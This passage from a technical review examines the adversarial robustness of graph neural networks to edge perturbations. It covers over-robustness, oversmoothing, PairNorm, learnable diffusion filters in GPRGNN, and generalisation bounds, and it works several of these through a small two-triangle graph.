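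$$\mathcal L(f)+\lambda_1\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2\mathcal L^{\text{over}}(f,g),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights of zero or more. If $g$ is a Bayes classifier and the set of classifiers available to training contains one too, every solution is a Bayes classifier, whatever the weights. Greater emphasis on robustness therefore costs no accuracy.

The proof is short:

1. By definition, the Bayes classifier has the lowest possible $\mathcal L$.
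2. It always agrees with $g$, so it changes its prediction exactly when the correct label changes. Both robustness terms are zero.
3. Neither term can be negative, so no other classifier can make up for a higher $\mathcal L$ with lower robustness terms.
4. Any classifier that disagrees with the Bayes classifier with positive probability has a higher $\mathcal L$ and therefore a higher total.

Step 4 assumes that exact ties between classes have probability zero, which is true in the CSBM.

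The theorem follows almost directly from its definition of robustness. It still refutes the claim that graphs make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable, because it shows that one classifier can be both as accurate and as robust as possible in this sense. The converse is false, since a classifier can be perfectly robust but very inaccurate. Gosch and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always answers the opposite of the Bayes classifier. It never agrees with $g$ on the original graph, so by definition it has no adversarial or over-robust examples.

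The theorem's assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of practical adversarial training. The theorem covers one added node in a graph whose other labels are all known, whereas adversarial training on a citation network alters one graph to attack many nodes at once, and a single new edge can change the evidence about both nodes it connects. The theorem's objective is also defined in terms of $g$, but someone who could compute $g$ could use it to classify the nodes.

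Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs can represent a Bayes classifier. Their GCN was 81.2% accurate at $K=1$, more than ten points below the optimum, though a trained network can fall short of what its design permits. In *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023) developed an algorithm for CSBM graphs with only some labels known. They conjecture that it is optimal, and found that it could be considerably more accurate than existing GNNs. If a network's design means it cannot represent a Bayes classifier, the theorem no longer applies, and it may have to give up accuracy for robustness even with a perfect perturbation set.

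### Real graphs

The probabilities that generated a real graph are unknown, so its Bayes classifier can't be computed, and Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect signs of over-robustness. In the CSBM, the correct label rarely stays the same after more edge changes than the node has links, at least for $K\le 3$. On Cora-ML, they linked correctly classified papers to similar papers from one other topic until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that started with one link, this took a median of more than ten added links. When only 20 papers per class had labels for training and the attacker used the topic that required the most links, the average for such papers was above 40 on all four citation networks tested.

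Adding label propagation reduced these numbers without a clear loss of accuracy. With most labels known, the GCN classified 87.1% of Cora-ML's test papers correctly on its own and 86.7% with label propagation, a difference well within the variation between data splits. With few labels, label propagation alone was no better than chance, but adding it to the GCN still lowered the number of links that predictions withstood.

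A classifier that predicts the same topic for a paper after it gains ten links to another topic looks over-robust, but Gosch and colleagues call this a conjecture. The paper's words might identify its topic so clearly that ten misleading citations should not matter. The CSBM also treats every link as independent evidence once the classes are known, whereas citations cluster. If a paper cites five closely related papers, the last four may add little information about its topic.

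The "correct label" can mean either the target's actual class or the class that is most likely given the graph. In the CSBM experiment, the program assigns the target's class before the attack, and the attack changes only which class is most likely. Similarly, in Dai and colleagues' credit-scoring example, a fraudster who acquires several creditworthy contacts is still a fraudster. The Bayes classifier would count these contacts as evidence of creditworthiness because it assumes that every link arose in the ordinary way. A lender who knows that applicants fake contacts should give contacts less weight, even if this means misjudging some honest customers whose contacts are real.

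Other attacks fit the definition of over-robustness better. Gosch and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's new links accurately reflect who controls it, so a model that is insensitive to them misses the takeover. The perturbation set for adversarial training should therefore depend on whether the attacker is falsifying links or the new links reflect a real change.

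### Attempts to find another judge

*AHSG* (2024), which describes an attack on GNNs, also argues that neither budgets nor constraints on graph statistics reliably preserve a graph's meaning. It proposes limiting how far the attack can change the graph's latent representations, the internal vectors that a network computes from the graph. This works on real graphs, but it relies on a trained network to check whether the meaning is preserved, and that network may miss the same changes as the network under attack. If a GCN's representation barely changes when a node gains links to the wrong class, a small change in the representation does not prove that the correct label is the same.

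Another approach is to choose a task whose answer a program can calculate. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles and cycles of four nodes. After each edge change, an exact algorithm updates the correct count. It only needs to examine the area around the changed edge, because any pattern that appears or disappears must contain both of its ends. This allows a perturbation set that combines a budget with a guarantee that the answer stays the same:

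$$\mathcal P^{c}_{\Delta}(G)=\{\tilde G:\tilde G\text{ has at most }\Delta\text{ edge changes and }C(\tilde G)=C(G)\},$$

where $C$ is the count. Campi and colleagues tested two kinds of network on artificial graphs with 30 nodes. They summarised the results over different budgets in a score, where 0 means robust throughout and 1 means not robust at any budget. For cycles of four nodes, one of the networks, PPGN, scored 0.95 when the attacker could change the count and 0.92 when the count had to stay the same. Its errors were therefore mostly genuine failures and not a result of changing the correct answer. Campi and colleagues also cite earlier work that tests neural solvers for combinatorial problems with changes whose effect on the answer is known. But neither method can determine a paper's topic.

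Recent definitions of robustness still rely on budgets. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) defines the perturbation set by the size of the change, and asks whether real attackers can rewrite arbitrary edges, an assumption behind many attacks. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) specifies a set of "fragile" edges and sets global and local budgets. Under its definition, a prediction is robust if no permitted change alters it, even if some of those changes would alter the correct label.

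## How repeated averaging makes all nodes look alike

Liu and colleagues' other reason for doubting adversarial training on graphs is oversmoothing, in which node representations become more alike as a network adds layers of averaging. This effect follows from the linear algebra of the GCN layer.

### Many layers as a power of one matrix

Let $\hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ be the GCN's averaging matrix. Without the nonlinear function $\sigma$, the weight matrices of $k$ layers multiply into a single matrix $W$, and the output is

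$$H^{(k)}=\hat A^{k}XW.$$

This linear network, called SGC, is almost as accurate as a GCN. In Zhao and Akoglu's tests on Cora, SGC classified 81.5% of the papers correctly, compared with 82.1% for the GCN.

The matrix $\hat A$ has $n$ eigenvectors $u_i$, one for each node of the graph. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the nodes that averaging multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, without changing the pattern's shape. Any set of features is a sum of such patterns, so

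$$\hat A^{k}X=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^{k}\,u_iu_i^{\top}X.$$

On a connected graph, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and all the others lie strictly between −1 and 1. After ten layers, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5 has shrunk to 0.1% of its original size, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 90%. Eventually only the pattern with eigenvalue 1 remains, and its value at node $i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$. If the graph has several unconnected components, each component has its own such pattern.

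A node's representation therefore comes to depend only on its degree and component. Two papers in the same component with the same number of links end up with identical representations, whatever words they contain.

*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes the speed of this collapse with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the differences across all edges:

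$$E(H)=\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{edges}}\left\|\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}}-\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}}\right\|^2.$$

On a connected graph, each round of averaging multiplies the energy by at most $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than the leading one.

### Two triangles joined by an edge

In a graph of two triangles joined by one edge, the nodes of one triangle start with the feature +1 and those of the other with −1. Each layer replaces every node's feature with the unweighted average of its own feature and its neighbours'. This averaging has the same eigenvalues as the GCN's weighted version, but its leading eigenvector has the same value at every node.

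In the positive triangle, let $x$ be the value of the two nodes away from the bridge and $y$ the value of the node on it. The bridge node's neighbour in the other triangle has the value $-y$, so one layer gives

$$x'=\frac{2x+y}{3},\qquad y'=\frac{2x+y-y}{4}=\frac{x}{2}.$$

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the bridge | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
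| On the bridge | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The first layer leaves the nodes away from the bridge unchanged, because all their neighbours also hold +1. After that, the other triangle influences them through the bridge node. In the long run, each layer multiplies every value by about 0.86, the positive solution of $\lambda^2-\tfrac23\lambda-\tfrac16=0$. After 30 layers, the nodes away from the bridge hold about 0.012 and their counterparts in the other triangle hold about −0.012.

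### When a real GCN collapses

*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* introduced the term oversmoothing in 2018 and proved that repeated averaging has this limit. (The printed theorem has the inverse square root of the degree, but the square root given in the paper's text is correct.) The paper illustrates the effect with a social network of 34 karate club members who belong to two groups. The GCN outputs for the two groups were poorly separated after one layer, fairly well separated after two, and mixed together after three to five. These GCNs were untrained, with random weights, so the illustration does not show what a trained network would do.

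A real GCN also has weights and a nonlinear function in each layer. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended the result to this case. Let $d_{\mathcal M}(H)$ be the distance between $H$ and the set $\mathcal M$ of representations that reflect only degree and component. They proved that

$$d_{\mathcal M}(H^{(k)})\le (s\lambda)^k\, d_{\mathcal M}(H^{(0)}),$$

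where $s$ is the most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Averaging shrinks the distance by at least the factor $\lambda$, the weights can enlarge it by at most the factor $s$, and replacing negative numbers with zero never increases it. Collapse is therefore certain if $s\lambda<1$. With larger weights, the theorem guarantees nothing.

This condition is very restrictive on sparse graphs. For real citation networks, Oono and Suzuki give a threshold $1/\lambda$ of about 1.0036. If $s$ is below 1, all representations shrink to zero, so the theorem is informative only for $s$ between 1 and 1.0036. Even at $s=1$, it guarantees only that the distance will halve within about 192 layers. The bound depends on the pattern that fades most slowly, such as a difference between two large clusters with few links between them. Most other patterns fade faster.

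Graphs mix faster when they are denser or when an attacker has inserted edges between clusters. To test their theory, Oono and Suzuki added random edges to Cora until the threshold rose to 1.11. In almost all configurations, GCNs with weights above the threshold were more accurate than those with weights below it. When they trained a three-layer GCN without restricting its weights, $s$ stayed above the threshold. Training can therefore move a network out of the range in which collapse is certain.

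In *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Cai and Wang simplified the proof by tracking the Dirichlet energy and extended it to the leaky ReLU, another common nonlinear function.

### Why a few rounds of averaging help

A few rounds of averaging help because they remove some of the noise in the features before they remove the difference between classes.

Suppose one of the two non-bridge nodes in the positive triangle has the feature −0.5 instead of +1, perhaps because a paper on one topic uses the vocabulary of another. A classifier that uses only the sign of the feature misclassifies this node. After one layer of averaging, the node's value is $(-0.5+1+1)/3=0.5$, and all six signs are correct. With more layers, all the values approach −0.225, the degree-weighted average of the features. The bridge node of the positive triangle turns negative at the sixth layer, and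 the other two at the ninth.

Averaging shrinks a pattern faster the closer its eigenvalue is to 0, so much of the noise fades before the class difference does. In this graph, the leading eigenvalue is 1, the class difference between the triangles has eigenvalue 0.86, and the other four patterns have eigenvalues 0.17, −0.19, 0 and 0. Each layer shrinks noise in those four patterns by at least 80%, but shrinks the class difference by only 14%.

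Keriven analysed this effect in *Not too little, not too much* (2022) for linear networks on random graphs whose edges and features both depend on the labels. Averaging shrinks the minor directions in the data faster than the principal ones, which helps if the principal ones carry the labels. In some cases he could predict the best number of rounds of averaging quite accurately. In *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish between denoising, which makes nodes of the same class more alike, and mixing, which does the same to nodes of different classes. They also found that feeding some of the original features back in at every layer reduced oversmoothing at greater depths, but the networks still worked best when they were shallow.

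### PairNorm

Deep networks have more weights, which makes them easier to overfit and harder to train. Zhao and Akoglu therefore studied SGC, which has the same number of weights however often it averages. They measured oversmoothing by the average distance between the representations of all pairs of nodes:

$$\text{row-diff}(H)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|h_i-h_j\|_2.$$

A companion measure, col-diff, rescales the features and then compares them with one another in the same way. On Cora, both measures fell with each round of averaging. The gap between training and test loss narrowed for the first four rounds, after which more averaging began to hurt.

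PairNorm, their remedy, keeps the sum of squared distances between all pairs of nodes constant. After each layer, it subtracts the mean representation from every node and rescales the result:

$$h_i^{c}=h_i-\frac1n\sum_{j}h_j,\qquad h_i'=r\,\frac{h_i^{c}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_j\|h_j^{c}\|_2^2}}.$$

The constant $r$ sets the overall scale. Averaging brings linked nodes closer together, so if the total stays the same, unlinked nodes must on average move apart. In the example with the noisy node, the positive triangle's values are all negative by the ninth layer, but subtracting the mean of −0.225 makes them positive again and leaves the other triangle's values negative.

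PairNorm slowed the loss of accuracy in deep networks but did not improve the best results on the usual benchmarks. On Cora, it lowered the GCN's best accuracy from 82.1% to 79.0%. Zhao and Akoglu attribute the lack of improvement to these benchmarks needing no more than four layers.

They then made the task require more depth by removing the features of all unlabelled nodes, so that information had to travel further from the labelled ones. On Cora, PairNorm raised SGC's accuracy in this setting from 42.3% to 74.5%. On a co-authorship network of computer scientists, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 86.0%, and the best number of layers rose from 2 to 20. But for the GCN on Cora, ordinary skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised accuracy from 58.2% to 72.1%, almost as much as PairNorm did (73.1%). Skip connections also make deep networks easier to train, so it's unclear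 how much of the improvement came from less smoothing.

### What makes deep networks fail

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* that researchers have blamed averaging for an ordinary training problem. They built GCNs with 128 layers and removed the averaging, the weights or the nonlinear function in turn. The representations converged at an exponential rate whenever the network had the nonlinear function, even without averaging. They converged much more slowly with averaging alone.

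The nodes converged quickly because all their values shrank toward zero. With the usual starting weights, replacing negative numbers with zero roughly halves the mean square of the values at each layer, so after 20 layers it is about a millionth of its original size. The gradients, which training needs to adjust the weights, also become tiny. The slow convergence under averaging alone also fits Oono and Suzuki's finding that some patterns in a citation network can survive hundreds of rounds.

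Park and colleagues then trained GCNs with skip connections and batch normalisation, which gives each feature a fixed mean and spread across the nodes. Accuracy remained stable up to 1,024 layers on most of their eight datasets, and up to the 64 or 512 layers they could test on the two largest. But these remedies also counteract oversmoothing, because skip connections preserve less smoothed features and batch normalisation centres and rescales features much as PairNorm does. The result therefore does not show which problem the remedies solved.

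Another of their experiments, from which they conclude that a GCN can recover from oversmoothing, is less convincing. They gave every node the same features and found that GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of their normal accuracy. But when a GCN collapses, its features become proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$, so they are identical only if all nodes have the same degree. Oono and Suzuki prove that a GCN layer without added constants can never leave this collapsed state. If the features are identical instead, a GCN's first layer already produces different values for nodes in different surroundings. The graph attention network could not produce these differences, because its weights always add up to one, and it failed the test.

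Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, agrees that the failure is in training, but he attributes it to averaging. During training, the prediction errors travel backwards through the layers, and the network averages them on the way. Suppose a very deep network gives every node in the two triangles the same output, and the labels are +1 in one triangle and −1 in the other. The last layer soon learns the best constant, which is zero. Each prediction is then wrong by 1, but in opposite directions in the two triangles, so the errors cancel out when averaged. The earlier layers therefore receive almost no signal to change, although the loss is still high.

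Keriven proves that this happens to GNNs under certain conditions and need not happen to networks without a graph. Large enough learned weights could prevent the collapse, but ordinary training does not find them. His proofs do not cover networks with skip connections or normalisation, and they assume plain averages, whereas the GCN's averaging weights do not add up to one. Arroyo and colleagues, in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025), also connect oversmoothing directly to the mechanism that makes gradients vanish. If they and Keriven are right, smoothing and training difficulties are not competing explanations.

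Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, question whether the usual measures of oversmoothing capture what matters. When they doubled the weights in every layer of a GCN, its Dirichlet energy rose instead of falling, although the doubling only rescales the representations and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. When they divided the energy by the overall size of the representations, it stayed nearly flat with or without the doubling. Accuracy depends on whether a classifier can still separate the classes. In the two-triangle graph with the noisy node, a cut-off at −0.225 separates the triangles at any depth, as long as the computer stores enough decimal places.

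Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) suggest in *Position* that a network may also gain nothing from depth because distant nodes have little to do with the label. They compared a GCN, a GCN with PairNorm, and GCNII, which Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Simple and Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*. GCNII mixes a share of the initial representation into every layer and limits how much each layer's learned transformation changes its input. In the two-triangle example without noise, if each node kept a tenth of its original feature in every layer, the nodes away from the bridge would settle at about 0.49 rather than zero. The table shows accuracy at different depths.

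| Graph | Network | 2 layers | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1% | 74.3% | 36.0% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Cora | GCN with PairNorm | 69.6% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 43.0% | 36.4% | 38.5% |
| Cora | GCNII | 76.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 67.3% | 76.3% |
| Pubmed | GCN | 87.7% | 86.1% | 83.0% | 79.3% | 63.2% | 40.5% |
| Pubmed | GCNII | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.2% | 88.6% |

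The GCN's constant 31.9% accuracy on Cora suggests that it gave every paper the same class, since the largest class contains about 30% of the papers. Its abrupt failure between four and eight layers looks more like failed training than gradual mixing. GCNII avoided this failure, but on Cora it was no more accurate with 64 layers than with two. Preventing the failure of deep networks therefore brings little benefit on these citation networks.

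That isn't true of every graph. In experiments by Park and colleagues, GCNs with both remedies did best at greater depths on arXiv and on Squirrel and Chameleon, two Wikipedia networks with little homophily. The dispute also continues. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) argues that the problem goes beyond training technique and proposes two designs that keep differences between nodes from disappearing.

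### How deep the networks in use are

Park and colleagues found that researchers who tune the depth of publicly available GNNs mostly consider fewer than ten layers. Even on tests designed to require information from distant nodes, they usually consider fewer than six. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* reports that most of the measured performance on the usual datasets comes from averaging over neighbours rather than from depth or nonlinearity.

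On citation networks, averaging still helps in a two-layer GCN like Kipf and Welling's, so oversmoothing cannot explain why such a network would be hard to train against edge perturbations.

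## Whether resisting every edge change costs accuracy

Liu and colleagues may be right that a GCN cannot resist every edge change without losing the accuracy it gains from using each node's neighbours, even though oversmoothing requires many layers. Their argument does not separate the smoothing that a single layer does from the oversmoothing that comes with depth. The two-triangle graph shows how much damage an attack does with one layer and how much more with several.

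### Two added edges in the two-triangle graph

In the original graph, only the bridge connects the two classes. Suppose an attacker adds two edges that pair each node away from the bridge with one in the other triangle. Every node now has two neighbours in its own class and one in the other. If the nodes of one triangle start with +1 and those of the other with −1, one layer gives each node of the positive triangle the value

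$$\frac{1+1+1-1}{4}=0.5.$$

All nodes now have the same number of links, so the GCN's weighted average gives the same result. The next layer again averages three values of one sign with one of the other, so every layer halves the signal.

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph, away from the bridge | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Original graph, on the bridge | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
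| Attacked graph, every node | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.016 |

At the nodes away from the bridge, the two edges remove half of the signal with one layer, 70% with two and 97% with six. On real graphs with homophily, attackers also mostly add edges between classes, according to the theoretical analysis in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021).

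Every value in the table still has the correct sign, so the weaker signal alone does not cause errors. Errors appear when the features are also noisy. Suppose again that one of the two non-bridge nodes in the positive triangle starts with −0.5 instead of +1. In the original graph, averaging corrects this error after one layer, and all six signs stay correct up to the fifth. In the attacked graph, all three positive nodes have the value 0.125 after one layer, which still has the correct sign. After two layers, their values are −0.125, −0.03 and −0.03, so a classifier that uses the sign misclassifies all three.

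These errors come from the way the network combines each node's neighbours. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) attribute the success of edge attacks to the GCN's weighted mean. They compare ways of combining neighbours by their breakdown point, the share of inputs that an attacker must control to distort the result without limit. A single extreme neighbour can do this to a mean, but a median withstands bad inputs until they make up about half of the total. If each layer in the noisy example took the median instead of the mean, the positive nodes would stay at 0.25 from the first layer on, and all six signs would be correct at any depth. In experiments on four real graphs, GCNs were considerably more robust when they used the median or the trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values.

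Liu and colleagues object that such rules are set by hand, so an attacker can design changes that get around them. The median does fail once most of a node's neighbours are wrong. But by then the neighbourhood is also evidence for the other class, and the correct label may have changed.

The two-triangle example leaves out much of what a real GCN does, since it has one feature, no learned weights and no nonlinear function. The attack is also large, with two edges equal to 29% of the original seven, though it stays within a cap of half the links at each node. The result also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of −0.225 instead of zero, the classifier would make no mistakes in the attacked graph until the fifth layer.

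Learned weights could restore some of the signal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Revisiting Oversmoothing in Deep GCNs* that a deep GCN's representations oversmooth before training, but the network learns to counteract this during training. In an evasion attack, however, the weights are already fixed when the attacker adds the edges. Weights that doubled every value would make up for the halving but would not correct the three wrong signs.

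### More edges within reach of each prediction

Depth also increases the number of edges that can influence a prediction. Suppose that every paper has four links and that no two papers share a neighbour by another route. With plain averages, a one-layer network's prediction for a paper depends on the paper's own four edges. With two layers it depends on 16 edges, with three layers on 52, and with six layers on 1,456. Real neighbourhoods overlap, so the actual numbers are smaller. (In a GCN, edges one step further away also have a slight influence, because each neighbour's weight depends on its degree.)

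The number of places where an attacker can add an edge also grows with each added layer. On a graph the size of Cora, an attacker who wants to change a one-layer network's prediction for one paper can choose from about 2,700 new edges, all touching that paper. With two layers, the new edge can also touch one of the paper's four neighbours, which gives about 13,500 choices. With three layers, there are about 46,000.

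Most of these additional edges do little to help an attacker mislead the network about a single paper, because they are too far from it. If the attacker links a new node directly to the paper, that node accounts for a sixth of the paper's average. If the attacker links it to one of the paper's neighbours, it accounts for a sixth of that neighbour's average, which makes up a fifth of the paper's, so the node accounts for only a thirtieth of the paper's average.

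An attacker with many targets gains more because each new edge affects more predictions. In the same graph, a new edge changes the representations of two papers if the model has one layer, 10 if it has two and 34 if it has three. The same global budget can therefore do more damage to a deeper model.

### Classifiers that no edge change can affect

If no edge change can alter a classifier's predictions, the classifier must ignore its input graph's edges. The simplest such classifier gives every node the same class. On Cora, it would be correct for about 30% of the papers, the share of the largest class. A more useful one classifies each paper by its words alone, like the network without averaging that Kipf and Welling compared with their GCN.

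A GCN can become the constant classifier but not the one that uses only features. To see why, take any two papers $i$ and $j$ and consider a graph in which their only link is to each other. Counting self-links, both have a degree of two, so the averaging step gives both of them

$$\frac{h_i+h_j}{2}.$$

From then on, the two papers have identical representations, whatever the weights and however many layers follow, so the GCN predicts the same class for both in this graph. If no edge change can alter its predictions, it must also predict the same class for both in every other graph. This is true of any two papers, so the GCN must give all papers the same class.

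Taken literally, the claim that a GCN cannot adapt to all feasible perturbations without losing its usefulness is correct, because a GCN always mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours in proportions that training cannot change. The claim holds at any depth, so oversmoothing is not the reason.

But the proof assumes an attacker who can cut two papers off from the rest of the graph. Capping the attacker at half the links at each node prevents this for any paper that starts with three or more links. Adversarial training also doesn't require predictions to stay constant, even on a graph the attacker can reach. Constant predictions would be undesirable, because the Bayes classifier changes its prediction when the correct label changes and loses no accuracy.

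Liu and colleagues' network, AN-GCN, is immune to edge changes because it does not use edges when it classifies a node. One network generates the node's position in the graph from random noise, and another, based on a GCN, classifies the node from this position. They report 82.7% accuracy, higher than the GCN they compared it with. Ignoring edges at prediction time therefore need not reduce accuracy if the network's weights already hold enough information about the graph. The approach is less useful for a paper added to the graph later, because the network would never use that paper's citations.

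### A network that learns how much to use its neighbours

GPRGNN, the network with which Gosch and colleagues had the most success, can choose any mixture of a node's own features and those of its surroundings. It works in two steps. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features into a score for every class, without looking at the edges. GPRGNN then combines these scores over the graph:

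$$Z=\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{k}H\right).$$

Here $H$ contains the scores, and the softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The term $\hat A^kH$ contains the scores after they have been averaged $k$ times, and the coefficient $\gamma_k$ determines how much they count. Training adjusts the coefficients, which can become negative, together with the neural network's weights. Gosch and colleagues call this learnable diffusion because the scores spread through the graph at a learned rate. They used $K=10$.

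If $\gamma_0=1$ and all other coefficients are zero, GPRGNN uses only the features. If only $\gamma_1$ is nonzero, it averages once, as a one-layer GCN does. The proof about two papers does not apply to GPRGNN, because with a positive $\gamma_0$ the papers can get different scores even if their only link is to each other.

In the attacked two-triangle graph without noise, coefficients of $\gamma_0=0.4$ and $\gamma_1=0.6$ would leave each node with $0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$ of its signal. One round of plain averaging leaves 0.5, and two leave 0.25. But the node with the misleading feature of −0.5 would end at −0.125, which has the wrong sign, whereas one round of plain averaging brings it to 0.125. Weighting a node's own features more heavily therefore protects nodes with informative features at the expense of those that need their neighbours to correct an error.

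The coefficients also define a filter. If a pattern of values over the nodes is an eigenvector of $\hat A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, GPRGNN multiplies it by

$$g(\lambda)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\lambda^k.$$

Patterns with eigenvalues near 1 change little from a node to its neighbours, while those with negative eigenvalues tend to reverse sign across edges. A low-pass filter mainly keeps the smooth patterns, and a high-pass filter gives more weight to those that reverse sign. The table gives $g(\lambda)$ for four choices of coefficients.

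| Filter | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 | λ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging twice: λ² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mixture: 0.4 + 0.6λ | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Slightly high-pass: 0.9 − 0.1λ | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The attack on the two triangles lowers the eigenvalue of the class difference from 0.86 to 0.5. Averaging twice then keeps a quarter of the difference, while the flatter filters keep much more. The flattest filters also keep more of the noise, which has eigenvalues of 0.25 and −0.25 in the attacked graph.

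### What adversarial training did to the filter

Gosch and colleagues adversarially trained GPRGNN on Citeseer with a global budget of 20%, once without and once with local budgets, and compared the learned filters with that of an ordinarily trained GPRGNN. Ordinary training produced a low-pass filter. Adversarial training with only the global budget produced a high-pass filter, with coefficients resembling those that GPRGNN's developers had found on graphs whose edges carry no information about the labels.

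Gosch and colleagues observed the same tendency on the karate club network, where they plotted how strongly each node influences each other node. When trained with only a global budget, GPRGNN learned to almost ignore the edges. They consider the result very robust but not very useful. Liu and colleagues predict a similar outcome, but here the perturbation set caused it. Without local caps, the attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods, so the edges the network sees during training are only weakly related to the labels, or even misleading, and it makes sense for the network to learn to ignore them.

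After adversarial training with local budgets, GPRGNN still used information from each node's neighbours. On Citeseer, its filter remained low-pass but let through a wider range of patterns than after ordinary training. Gosch and colleagues point out that this goes against an earlier theoretical result about which filters are stable when a graph changes. The theory may cover a different kind of change, since the attacks in training target the edge changes that do the most damage to the current network.

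High-pass filters did not necessarily make the network much less accurate. On Cora, GPRGNN classified 79.9% of unattacked papers correctly after training with only a global budget and 82.4% after training with local budgets as well, a difference not much larger than the standard errors. If the network trained with only a global budget had ignored the citations, its accuracy would probably have fallen further, although both networks also learned from predicted labels for the unlabelled papers, which would help a classifier that uses only features. The description of the network as almost ignoring the graph may therefore fit the karate club better than Cora.

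Once an attack pushes a GNN's accuracy below that of a features-only network, the user would be better off without the edges. On arXiv, it took twice as many edge changes to push GPRGNN below this threshold after adversarial training with a 10% budget as after ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore kept the edges worth using under larger attacks.

### Generalisation bounds and the number of layers

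Two theoretical papers offer some support for the idea that deep GCNs are harder to train against attacks. Both give upper bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and on its training data when both are attacked.

Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, study networks that classify whole graphs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for a GCN with $l$ layers is at most of the order of

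$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\,\Phi+\log(ml/\delta)}{\tau^2m}},\qquad \Phi=(s_1s_2\cdots s_l)^2\left[\left(\frac{f_1}{s_1}\right)^2+\dots+\left(\frac{f_l}{s_l}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of training graphs, $h$ the largest number of features in any layer, $B$ a limit on the size of the input features and $\epsilon$ the amount by which the attacker may change them. The margin $\tau$ is how far ahead the correct class must be for a training graph to count as correctly classified. For layer $i$, $s_i$ is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector, and $f_i$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

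Depth affects the bound through both $l$ and the product of the $s_i$. If every $s_i$ equals $s$ and the layers are otherwise alike, the main term grows roughly as $l^{1.5}s^l$. Going from two layers to six makes this term about five times as large for $s=1$ and about 26 times as large for $s=1.5$.

The bound has no term for an edge budget, although Sun and Lin let the attacker replace the adjacency matrix with any other. Whatever edges the graph has, the GCN's averaging matrix can't make the representations larger overall, so changing the edges does not loosen the bound. Sun and Lin conclude that for edge attacks, the error on the training data deserves more attention than the gap. The conflict between robustness and accuracy would appear in that training error, which the bound does not cover. For example, a constant classifier has almost no gap even though it is inaccurate, because it does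 about equally badly on the training graphs and new ones.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, study node classification and do include an edge budget. They ask how much the loss could change if one training node were replaced with another, since a network that depends little on any single example should do similarly well on new ones. For a GCN with $K$ layers, $n$ training nodes, $T$ updates of the weights and a learning rate of $\eta$, their bound on the average gap under edge attacks is of the order of

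$$(\eta KC)^T\left(\frac{2\alpha\,\epsilon_A}{d_{\min}+1}+\frac{KC}{n}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon_A$ is the edge budget, $d_{\min}$ is the lowest degree in the graph, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the loss gradient changes with the averaging matrix. The constant $C$ combines the sizes of the features, the weights and the averaging matrix. In a network with $K$ layers, $C$ raises the size of the averaging matrix to the power $(K^2+3K-2)/2$, which is 4 for two layers and 26 for six, so the bound can rise steeply with depth.

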